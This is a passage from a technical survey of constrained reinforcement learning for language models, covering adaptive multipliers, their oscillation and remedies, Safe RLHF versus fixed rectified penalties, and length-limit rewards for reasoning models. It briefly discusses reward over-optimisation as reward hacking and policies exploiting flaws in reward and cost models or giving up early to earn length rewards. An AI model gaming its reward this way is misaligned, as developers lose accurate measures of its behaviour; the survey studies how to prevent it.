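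The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that is strictly within the limits, which is known as Slater's condition. If the limit is 2%, a reference model that breaks the rule 1% of the time satisfies this condition. No policy can satisfy it when the limit is zero, because a violation rate can't be negative, and this is why the multiplier can then grow forever.

Strong duality can also fail when the agent doesn't know exactly how its environment behaves and must meet the limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a duality gap that disappears when the uncertainty is removed. A language-model agent that uses outside tools might face this uncertainty, but a chess generator doesn't, because writing a token always adds exactly that token.

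The theorem doesn't contradict Szepesvári's example. In that example the right multiplier is 1, and the maximum of the Lagrangian at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.4, which is what the best permitted policy earns. Duality gives the correct value and multiplier, but many policies achieve that value at that multiplier, and only some of them respect the limit. With a KL penalty, only the right policy achieves the maximum. However, the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the objective is no longer a fixed reward for each action. This fits *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs*, which shows that a broad class of goals, including constrained problems, can't be written as a reward that stays the same over time.

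Paternain and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't give a way to compute the solution, because evaluating $g$ at even one multiplier means solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. They show that using a neural network makes little difference to the solution if the network can closely approximate any policy, but this result assumes the best available parameters, which training may not find. If the policy is far from its optimum when the program measures the violation rate, the update follows the slope of a function other than $g$.

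## Why adaptive multipliers oscillate, and the remedies

The dual problem is well behaved if the policy reaches its optimum before each multiplier update. In practice, the policy and the multiplier both move a little at each step, each reacting to where the other was, and they can circle the solution without reaching it.

### One cycle, step by step

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example in which a policy chooses between two outputs. One earns a reward of 1 but breaks a rule, and the other earns 0 and obeys it. The violation rate may be at most 30%, the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.05, and the reference model breaks the rule exactly 30% of the time. The correct multiplier is 1, because the penalty then cancels the reward for breaking the rule, and the best policy is the reference model itself.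 Training therefore starts from the best policy and only has to find the multiplier.

The table follows the ordinary updates, calculated with Li and colleagues' step sizes of 0.6 and a multiplier that starts at zero.

| Update | Multiplier | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.09 | 82% |
| 9 | 1.98 | 65% |
| 12 | 2.32 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.11 | 0.7% |
| 27 | 0 | 7% |
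| 30 | 0 | 34% |
| 36 | 1.19 | 82% |

At first violations carry no penalty, so the policy produces more of them. The multiplier passes its correct value of 1 at update 6, but the violation rate is then 82%, so the multiplier keeps rising until the rate drops below 30%. By then it is at 2.32, more than twice its correct value.

The policy now overcorrects. The penalty for a violation exceeds the reward gained from it until about update 20, so the violation rate keeps falling, to 0.7%. The multiplier decays while the rate is under the limit and reaches zero at update 27. By then, violations increase net reward again, and the cycle repeats about every 30 updates. The rate and the multiplier each reverse direction only when the other is near its target, so they are never both on target at once.

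### An average within the limit, a final model outside it

The violation rate in this example averages 28.5% over one full cycle, which satisfies the limit. But if training stops at update 36, the final model breaks the rule 82% of the time, and if it stops at update 20, the model almost never breaks the rule but gives up nearly all the reward that the limit allowed.

Theorists call these two standards average convergence and last-iterate convergence. The usual guarantees for multipliers are of average convergence. In principle, a developer could use this guarantee by saving every version of the model and picking one at random for each output, but serving thousands of versions of a large model is impractical.

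Averaging the versions' parameters isn't a substitute. The only parameter in the example is the log-odds of a violation, and averaging it over the cycle gives a violation rate of 13%, not 28.5%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticizes multiplier methods for the same reason, since their guarantee is about an average and averaging the parameters of a large model isn't realistic.

### How fast the multiplier can safely move

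Near the solution, let $x$ be the error in the log-odds of a violation and $y$ the error in the multiplier. With a policy step size of $\alpha$ and a multiplier step size of $\eta$, the ordinary updates are approximately

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\beta)\,x_t - \alpha\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,v(1-v)\,x_t$$

where $v$ is the violation rate at the solution. While the pair is circling, each update multiplies the size of the swing by

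$$\sqrt{1-\alpha\beta+\alpha\eta\,v(1-v)}$$

The swings die out only if $\eta\,v(1-v) < \beta$. In the example, this requires a multiplier step below 0.24. Li and colleagues used 0.6, so the swings grow by about 2% per update until the floor at zero stops the growth.

The KL penalty damps the cycle by pulling the policy back towards the reference model. With $\beta = 0.001$, the multiplier step would have to be below 0.005 to keep the swings from growing. Without a KL penalty, the swings grow no matter how small the steps are. Li and colleagues show this for a related textbook problem in which neither side has any damping. Lowering the policy's learning rate $\alpha$ doesn't help, because $\alpha$ multiplies both terms and cancels out of the condition.

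The order of the updates also matters. If each multiplier update uses the new policy instead of the previous one, the last term under the square root disappears and, with the same step sizes, the swings shrink by 1.5% per update. The failure in the example is therefore avoidable, because it comes from using the previous policy to update a fast multiplier.

*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also describes the multiplier as sensitive to its update rate. In its experiments on GPT-2, an update that depends only on whether the limit is exceeded, not by how much, produced steadier behaviour.

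Oscillation can also occur without a multiplier. Feng and colleagues' chess generator began to oscillate after about 5,000 steps, although its filters and piece rule were fixed. They suggest replacing the entropy threshold, but not the piece limit, with softer adaptive multipliers, though they didn't test the idea.

A sharp threshold could plausibly cause a cycle by itself. Puzzles above the entropy cutoff each earn a reward of 1, so training concentrates on them, which lowers their entropy. Once they fall below the cutoff, they earn nothing, and the entropy bonus spreads the policy out again. A multiplier would make the incentive change gradually, but it would also add a second changing quantity, whose step size could be set badly. The closest evidence comes from the Skywork models, where an adaptive entropy coefficient prevented a collapse but left entropy unstable.

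### PID control and optimistic updates

The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations. It has no way to react to the fact that the violation rate is already falling. Engineers met the same problem in thermostats and cruise control, and their standard answer is PID control, which combines three terms. With $e_t = v_t - d$ for the excess over the limit $d$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; K_I\sum_{k\le t} e_k + K_P\,e_t + K_D\,(v_t - v_{t-1})\right)$$

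The integral term, with weight $K_I$, is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current excess, so it vanishes as soon as the policy is back at the limit. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, raises the penalty coefficient while violations are increasing and lowers it while they are falling.

Optimistic updates arrive at something similar from game theory. Each side predicts its opponent's next move by assuming that the latest change will continue. For the multiplier, this means replacing the latest excess with twice the latest minus the one before:

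$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(2e_t - e_{t-1}) = \lambda_t + \eta\,e_t + \eta\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Apart from the floor at zero, this is PID control with $K_P = K_I = \eta$ and no derivative term.

Li and colleagues' full method predicts the policy as well as the multiplier. At each step, it uses the previous provisional values to compute a provisional policy and a provisional multiplier. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real updates, using the provisional multiplier to update the policy and the provisional policy to update the multiplier.

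The next table compares these methods on the two-output example, close to the solution. All of them use step sizes of 0.6.

| Method | Change in the size of the swing per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updates, both at once | +2.3% |
| Ordinary updates, policy first | −1.5% |
| Optimistic multiplier only | −1.3% |
| Optimistic policy and multiplier | −5.8% |
| PID control with $K_I = 0.6$, $K_P = 1.8$, $K_D = 0$ | −11% |

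The example becomes unstable again if the proportional term is too strong, as it is at $K_P = 10$. Noise also limits how strong the term can be in practice. If the true violation rate is 2%, the rate measured in a batch of 256 outputs has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 3% between two batches may be only noise. The proportional and derivative terms pass that noise straight into the reward, while the integral term averages most of it out.

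Li and colleagues prove that under their method the last version of the policy converges to the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes bounded rewards, at least one policy strictly inside the limits, and a reference model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. A neural network can't represent every policy and learns from samples, so it is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

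The large-scale experiment uses a simpler version in which the policy follows ordinary PPO and only the multiplier is optimistic. In the small example, making only the multiplier optimistic was no better than updating the policy first. The program also adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive but makes it slow to grow back once it has decayed almost to zero.

### Bounded multipliers

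A cap on the multiplier limits how hard the penalty can push the policy in each update. In the cycle above, a cap of 1.5 would have reduced the strongest downward push from 0.79 to 0.3. But the cap has to be above the value needed to enforce the rule. With any cap below 1 in the example, violations still gain more reward than the penalty removes. A cap can also turn an adaptive penalty into a fixed one, as with the hybrid-vehicle controller in an earlier section, whose multiplier stayed near its maximum.

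Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a bounded version in 2023, for a different kind of limit. Their aim was to stop a language model from over-optimising its reward model, a form of reward hacking. Their method stays as close as possible to the reference model while bringing the reward up to a chosen target and no further. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented it as a baseline. With one reward model, the advantage used in training is

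$$A = (1-\mu)\,A_{\mathrm{KL}} + \mu\,A_{\mathrm{reward}}, \qquad -1 \le \mu \le 1$$

As $\mu$ rises towards 1, the objective puts more weight on earning reward and less on staying close to the reference model. The multiplier can be negative because the reward has to match the target exactly, so when the reward exceeds the target, a negative $\mu$ pushes it back down.

The original method kept $\mu$ within its bounds by passing an unbounded variable through the tanh function. Dai and colleagues found that this made the multiplier slow to respond, so it stayed high for too long after the policy had met its target and low for too long after the policy had stopped meeting it. Tanh is nearly flat close to its bounds, so if the underlying variable falls from 3 to 2, the multiplier falls only from 0.995 to 0.964. They replaced tanh with clipping, which keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1 but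 lets it respond at full speed as soon as the error changes sign. Their runs were short, with large batches and few updates, so the slow response did more harm than it would in a long run.

Even with clipping, this method was the most unstable of those compared, judging by the length of the model's responses, which varied unpredictably during training. None of the methods had a rule about length, so the variation is only indirect evidence about the multiplier, but it suggests that bounding a multiplier isn't enough to stabilize the policy.

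Taken to its limit, a bounded multiplier stops being adaptive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the multiplier as an opponent that picks the worst value from a bounded set, and they update it several times for each policy update. If those inner updates run to completion, the multiplier jumps to its cap $\Lambda$ whenever the rate exceeds the limit and to zero whenever it doesn't:

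$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda} \lambda\,(v-d) = \Lambda\,\max(0,\,v-d)$$

That is a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit. Liu and colleagues report that their method converged when they fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, to be helpful within a safety limit. Their convergence theorem assumes that the objective is curved in the multiplier, but the Lagrangian of a constrained problem is linear in it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this case.

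### What normalised advantages do to the multiplier

Under GRPO, doubling the multiplier often does not double the pressure against violations, although all of these remedies rely on that relationship. *EchoSpec* proved that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cancel the size of a fixed penalty, and this division affects an adaptive penalty too.

The table gives the differences in advantage after the division for two groups of eight outputs. In the mixed group, two outputs succeed within the rule, two succeed by breaking it, and four fail within the rule. In the failed group, all eight outputs fail and two of them break the rule. A success adds 1 to the reward and a violation subtracts $\lambda$.

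| Multiplier | Mixed group: obeying over breaking the rule, both successful | Mixed group: success over failure, both within the rule | Failed group: obeying over breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 0.25 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 0.02 | 2.31 |

In the failed group, the multiplier's size cancels, as it did for a fixed penalty, so letting it decay from 10 to 0.1 does not reduce the pressure against violations. In the mixed group, the multiplier works normally up to about 1, and then its effect saturates. Raising it further adds almost no pressure against violations but masks the difference between success and failure.

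If violations persist, the multiplier keeps climbing even though further increases have no effect on them. It then takes many updates to come back down, and throughout that time the policy learns little about the task.

One fix is to normalise the two signals separately and only then combine them:

$$A = \frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

The pressure is then proportional to $\lambda$ again, but it still varies with the violation rate $v$, because $\sigma_c$ is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$ within a group. The multiplier's effective weight is $2\lambda$ when four of eight outputs violate the constraint and about $3\lambda$ when only one does, so the penalty gets stronger as violations become rarer. Leaving out the division also avoids this variation.

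### Safe RLHF and its successors

Safe RLHF, published in 2024, is the starting point for most work on multipliers in chat models. It uses human comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. PPO then maximises the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, adjusting the multiplier during training.

Li and colleagues tested their optimistic multiplier in this setting. They fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes, including 0.5 for the multiplier, to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version ended within the safety limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored better on helpfulness and safety.

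This is good evidence that optimism makes training more tolerant of a badly chosen step size. It is weaker evidence on whether optimism beats an ordinary multiplier with a well-chosen step size, because the experiment didn't include that comparison. The experiment used the same reward and cost models to train and evaluate the policy, so the scores would miss any flaws in those models that the policy had learned to exploit.

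An adaptive multiplier depends on accurate cost measurements. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's cost model often flags harmless answers. The model is trained on both safe-or-unsafe labels and pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons soon outnumber the labels, since five responses to a prompt give five labels but ten pairs. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the model still has to score one of them as worse. In one example, it gave a score of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. These errors inflate the measured violation rate, so the multiplier rises and penalizes the policy for harmless answers.

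### The case for a fixed rectified penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes dropping the adaptive multiplier. Its method, CS-RLHF, uses a rectified penalty, which equals a fixed weight $\lambda$ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and zero when the cost is within the limit. Because $\lambda$ is fixed, it can't grow too large while the limit is exceeded and then take time to shrink.

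The paper proves that if rewards lie within $\pm R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the chosen policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least as high as that policy's reward. Any penalty must therefore be offset by extra reward, so the excess is at most the largest possible gain in reward divided by $\lambda$.

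That largest gain is $R_{\max}$ if rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. If rewards can also be negative, it is $2R_{\max}$, and the penalty must be twice as large as the theorem states. A small tolerance requires a large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the excess below 0.01 requires a $\lambda$ of 100.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, and it leaves out the KL penalty used in practice. The experiments don't rely on the theorem directly, since they use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by trial and don't use $R_{\max}$.

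A fixed rectified penalty can oscillate too, because it switches on and off at the limit. In the two-output example, a penalty of 2 leaves the violation rate jumping between about 24% and 37%. A penalty of 10 makes it swing between 0.3% and 39%, because a single update with the penalty on pushes the rate far below the limit, and the policy needs eight more updates to return. Smaller policy steps reduce these swings. With a penalty of 2 and a step one-tenth as large, the rate stays between about 29.4% and 30.6%. Smaller steps didn't stabilise the adaptive multiplier, because its stability didn't depend on the policy's step size. This is a point in favour of CS-RLHF, though it comes from a calculation on a toy problem.

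The paper's own tests compare finished models.

| Test | Judge | Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 120 jailbreak prompts | CS-RLHF's cost model | 98 (82%) | 14 (12%) |
| Correct handling of 450 XSTest prompts | People | 400 (89%) | 416 (92%) |
| More harmless answer, 1,172 pairs | People | 455 wins | 677 wins |
| More helpful answer, 1,172 pairs | People | 503 wins | 602 wins |

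Jailbreak prompts are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The largest difference in the table was measured with the cost model that CS-RLHF was trained to satisfy. Human judges also preferred CS-RLHF, but by a much smaller margin. Its win rates for harmlessness were only 52% and 51% against two methods that align a model for helpfulness and safety in successive stages.

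These results don't show whether a fixed penalty is better than a multiplier, because CS-RLHF also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. That change alone could have a large effect. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the old cost model rated 94 as safe and the new one rated 786 as safe, of which human experts confirmed 714. A policy trained with the old cost model was therefore trained to satisfy a badly distorted measure of safety, whether the penalty was fixed or adaptive.

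Separating the effect of the new cost model from that of the fixed penalty would take two more runs, one with the old cost model and a fixed penalty, and one with the new cost model and a multiplier. One of the paper's stated questions is whether training is more stable, but its main experiments don't measure stability, so the claim that a fixed penalty avoids the multiplier's swings in a large language model still lacks a direct test.

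## Length limits in language models: the methods compared on one rule

A limit on answer length is a counting rule like the piece limit, but language models break it far more often before training starts, especially reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, used more than 4,000 tokens on 85.6% of its attempts at the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024.

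The extra tokens are often useful. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write answers of any requested length, and its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the length. Words that signal self-checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones. A length limit therefore conflicts with accuracy more directly than a piece limit conflicts with puzzle quality.

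### Why answers grow

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the answer's length doesn't affect it. Suppose double-checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 55% and doubles the length. The average reward still rises by 0.05, so training reinforces double-checking.

GRPO can also lengthen wrong answers, because it averages the update over the tokens of each answer. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer gets one-twentieth of the penalty. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, reports that very long answers often contain gibberish and repetition, which this averaging penalizes too weakly. It gives every token in the batch equal weight instead.

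Answers don't always grow during training, because every run has a maximum length. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with ordinary GRPO and a cap of about 4,000 tokens. Its average answer on four maths benchmarks shrank from 5,176 tokens to 3,484, although the reward had no length term.

### What a cut-off does to an unfinished answer

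Stopping generation at the limit is a hard constraint, even simpler than a counting mask. But an answer cut off mid-calculation usually has no result, whereas a chessboard without a second queen is still a complete board.

A method called S1 enforces a token budget by forcing the model to move on to its final answer when the budget runs out. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their models to work within a budget, and these models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1 at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. S1 only intervenes during generation, so the gap also includes the benefit of that training.

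During training, a cut-off amounts to withholding the reward:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct and has at most } N \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats a cut-off as a special case of a general formula that adds a correctness reward to a weighted length reward. In this case the correctness reward is zero, so a correct answer gets no reward unless it fits within the limit $N$. The trained model can still exceed $N$ if it is run with a higher cap.

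Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, studied this reward with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 attempts per question. Early in training, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half the questions, mainly because they all exceeded the limit. This made every advantage zero, so the model learned nothing from those questions. Later, all 16 attempts succeeded on nearly 40% of questions. These were mostly easy questions with short answers, and the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

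The researchers kept the cut-off and changed the training algorithm. They:

- divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group,
- let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, since many of them were words such as "Wait" that start a new line of reasoning, and
- replaced questions on which all attempts had earned the same reward.

With these changes, DeepSeek-R1-7B's average answer on AIME fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%. The researchers then tried several more elaborate length penalties with the same algorithm. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none improved on the best balance overall. At least for this model, the algorithm seems to have mattered more than the shape of the penalty.

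### Removing cut-off answers or penalizing them gradually

In *DAPO*, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, so sound reasoning cut off at the length limit gets the same reward as a wrong answer. To avoid this, the developers first tried removing truncated samples, which they call overlong filtering.

They also added a penalty that rises near the limit. With their settings, the penalty for an answer of $n$ tokens is

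$$P(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \le 16{,}384 \\ (n - 16{,}384)/4{,}096 & \text{if } 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ 1 & \text{if } n > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5. One of 20,480 tokens earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up early on a problem it would have solved.

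The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and added their changes one at a time. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30% with plain GRPO and 36% with removal of over-long answers. It rose to 38% when unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, 41% with the gradual penalty, 42% with equal token weights and 50% after they replaced questions that gave no training signal. Each gain depends on the changes already in place, so the 3 points from the gradual penalty might be larger or smaller in a different order. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether removal or the gradual penalty made over-long answers rarer.

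*VL Norm* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested removal and the gradual penalty on Countdown, the number puzzle from the entropy experiments, with a 3-billion-parameter model. Removal led to the longest answers, probably because over-long answers were no longer penalized, and the gradual penalty led to the shortest. Neither method improved accuracy.

### Penalties for missing a requested length

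Aggarwal and Welleck put the limit in the prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question, with a random target between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

where $n$ is the answer's length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, and missing it by more than 3,333 cancels the reward for a correct answer. If the target is 100 tokens, a correct answer of 3,600 earns −0.05, while a wrong answer of exactly 100 earns 0. For extreme targets, the model can therefore earn more by meeting the length and failing the question.

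A second reward treats the target as a maximum:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so there is no reward for a short failure. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit and 0.2 when it is 1,000 tokens over.

On maths questions, the average length was within about 3% of the target, but long and short answers offset each other in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this problem, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. Before the longer training, the average error was 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. A model trained with the same cap but no length reward was about 1 percentage point more accurate than the exact-length model and as accurate as the maximum-length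 model.

Developers have also used these rewards outside the original experiment. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps of training with the exact-length reward, followed by about 100 with the maximum-length reward, for budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

### How a length reward crowds out accuracy

Developers often add a separate reward for staying within the length limit. This reward is much easier to earn than one for solving a hard problem, and under GRPO it can dominate the training signal.

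Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and each attempt earns 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within the limit. The last three columns show the advantages under different methods.

| Attempt | Correct | Within limit | Total reward | Rewards added, then normalised | Each reward normalised separately | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 | +1.73 |
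| B | No | Yes | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| C | No | Yes | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| D | No | No | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

With the ordinary method, each of the two short wrong answers gets the same advantage as the one correct answer, so the update mostly trains the model to be brief.

The effect is stronger when correct answers are rare. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer. Rewards in those groups differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small they were. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music notation into programs, points out that the reward with the higher variance can dominate a sum of rewards. A reward earned half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.14 for one earned 2% of the time.

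This also explains why a smaller weight on the length reward may not help. If every attempt is wrong, the weight cancels out, just as the size of a fixed penalty did. *GDPO* reports that reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because the weight had just as little effect when the researchers normalised each reward separately, which stops the weight from cancelling within a group.

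The paper's main proposal is to normalise each reward separately, which gives the method its name, GDPO. GDPO then adds the normalised rewards and rescales the totals over the whole batch. In the example, the correct answer now has the highest advantage, although the combined advantage of the two short wrong answers is still slightly higher.

Leaving out the division worked badly in a related experiment that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools in a required format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with ordinary GRPO, 81% with separate normalisation and 0% without the division. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, but the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. Without the division, groups whose outputs differed only in format probably had too little influence on training. The division can therefore preserve the effect of a small reward, although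 it also lets length outweigh accuracy.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

A more direct remedy is to give short wrong answers no length reward. Only attempt A then has a positive advantage, as the last column of the table shows.

The GDPO paper tests this on DeepSeek-R1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens. When the model always received the length reward, it reached nearly the full length score early in training, while its correctness score dropped. Giving the length reward only for correct answers greatly reduced that drop. With separate normalisation, final accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

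The increase in violations probably has the same cause as the chess generator's problem with failed boards. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, so the reward doesn't discourage long wrong answers. On MATH, where the model gets about 94% of questions right, only 1.4% of answers exceeded the limit. This fits the explanation, but the published figures don't show how many of the over-long answers were wrong.

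*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) closes this gap by giving any answer over the maximum length a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer within the limit. Its other length term applies only to correct answers. The drawback is that the model now gets a higher expected reward for giving up early than for making a long attempt that is likely to fail.

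Arora and Zanette's version has no fixed limit. As *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes it, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n - \bar n}{s}\right)\right)$$

where $\bar n$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same question, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.63. With $\alpha$ no higher than 1, every correct answer earns more than a wrong one. Hard questions can keep long answers because the comparison is only with other answers to the same question, but for that reason the method can't enforce a particular budget.

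### A multiplier on length

*LACONIC* applies an adaptive multiplier to a token budget $B$. An answer of $n$ tokens earns

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,\max\left(0, \frac{n - B}{B}\right)$$

The multiplier follows the same update as before, with $\bar n/B - 1$ in place of $v - d$, where $\bar n$ is the average length in the batch. Its cap is $B/(n_{\max} - B)$, where $n_{\max}$ is the maximum length in training. This cap is just low enough that a correct answer never gets a lower reward than a short wrong one. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1.

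The researchers first tried the standard Lagrangian, which uses $(n - B)/B$ without the maximum and so gives a bonus for every token below the budget. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, an answer of a few tokens earns almost 0.3 even when it is wrong. The model then gets more reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 30% chance of solving within the budget. In one training run with a small maths model, answers shrank to under 10 tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, as expected once short answers had lowered the multiplier.

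Removing the bonus stopped the collapse but left some incentive to give up. At $\lambda = 0.3$, an attempt at twice the budget incurs a penalty of 0.3, so it is still not worth making if the chance of success is below 30%. A length reward that depends on correctness avoids this but allows long failures.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's average accuracy on the four maths benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, and its average answer length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. This length is 23% over budget, and the average on AIME was almost 4,000 tokens. The multiplier enforces the budget on training questions, where no answer can exceed the cap, while the tests used different questions and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

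The same study compared adaptive and fixed weights for a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Weight on excess length | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,484 | 48.4% |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 3,396 | 46.8% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2,897 | 45.6% |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 1,528 | 41.5% |
| Adaptive | 1,643 | 47.1% |

The adaptive version was 5.6 points more accurate than the fixed weight that gave answers of similar length. This is surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same optimum. The adaptive version may have done better because it penalized length heavily at first and less once the answers had become shorter, but the experiment doesn't test this.

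The small effect of the 0.001 weight is also hard to explain. In a group where every answer is correct, group normalisation cancels the weight, so 0.001 should shorten answers as strongly as 0.05. Either groups with both right and wrong answers dominated training, or the cancellation matters less in practice than the algebra implies.

The multiplier's step size had little effect on the results. Across a tenfold range, average accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and answers were about 2,100 tokens long for a budget of 1,500. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It says that removing the bonus lowers accuracy by at most $B/n_{\max}$, which is 50 percentage points for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000.

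Two other papers set up the constraint differently. *Leash* (2025) starts with a limit on the length of every answer, then relaxes it to a limit on the average length because that is easier to optimise. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises length while keeping accuracy above a threshold. As long as accuracy is high enough, its multiplier stays small and the length budget shrinks. This method suits a developer who can say how much accuracy a task needs but not how many tokens.

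### Compliance and accuracy side by side

The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 unless otherwise noted. Arrows show the change from the starting model or, for DAPO, from the previous step of the ablation.

| Method | Can violations remain? | Compliance | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced final answer (S1), 1.5B model | No | Set by the program | 20–25 points below L1 at short budgets, several benchmarks | Aggarwal and Welleck |
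| Cut-off with zero reward, 7B | Yes | Average of 3,230 tokens, limit 4,000 | 55.4% → 55.6% | Liu and colleagues, *DLER* |
| Removal of cut-off answers, 32B | Yes | Not in the ablation | 30% → 36% | *DAPO* |
| Gradual penalty near the limit, 32B | Yes | Not in the ablation | 38% → 41% | *DAPO* |
| Penalty for missing a requested length, 1.5B | Yes | Typical error of 18% on maths | About 1 point below training without it, several benchmarks | Aggarwal and Welleck |
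| Length reward always paid, GRPO, 7B | Yes | 2.1% over 4,000 tokens | 55.4% → 50.2% | Liu and colleagues, *GDPO* |
| Length reward always paid, GDPO, 7B | Yes | 0.2% over | 55.4% → 53.1% | Liu and colleagues, *GDPO* |
| Length reward only if correct, GRPO, 7B | Yes | 29.2% over | 55.4% → 53.3% | Liu and colleagues, *GDPO* |
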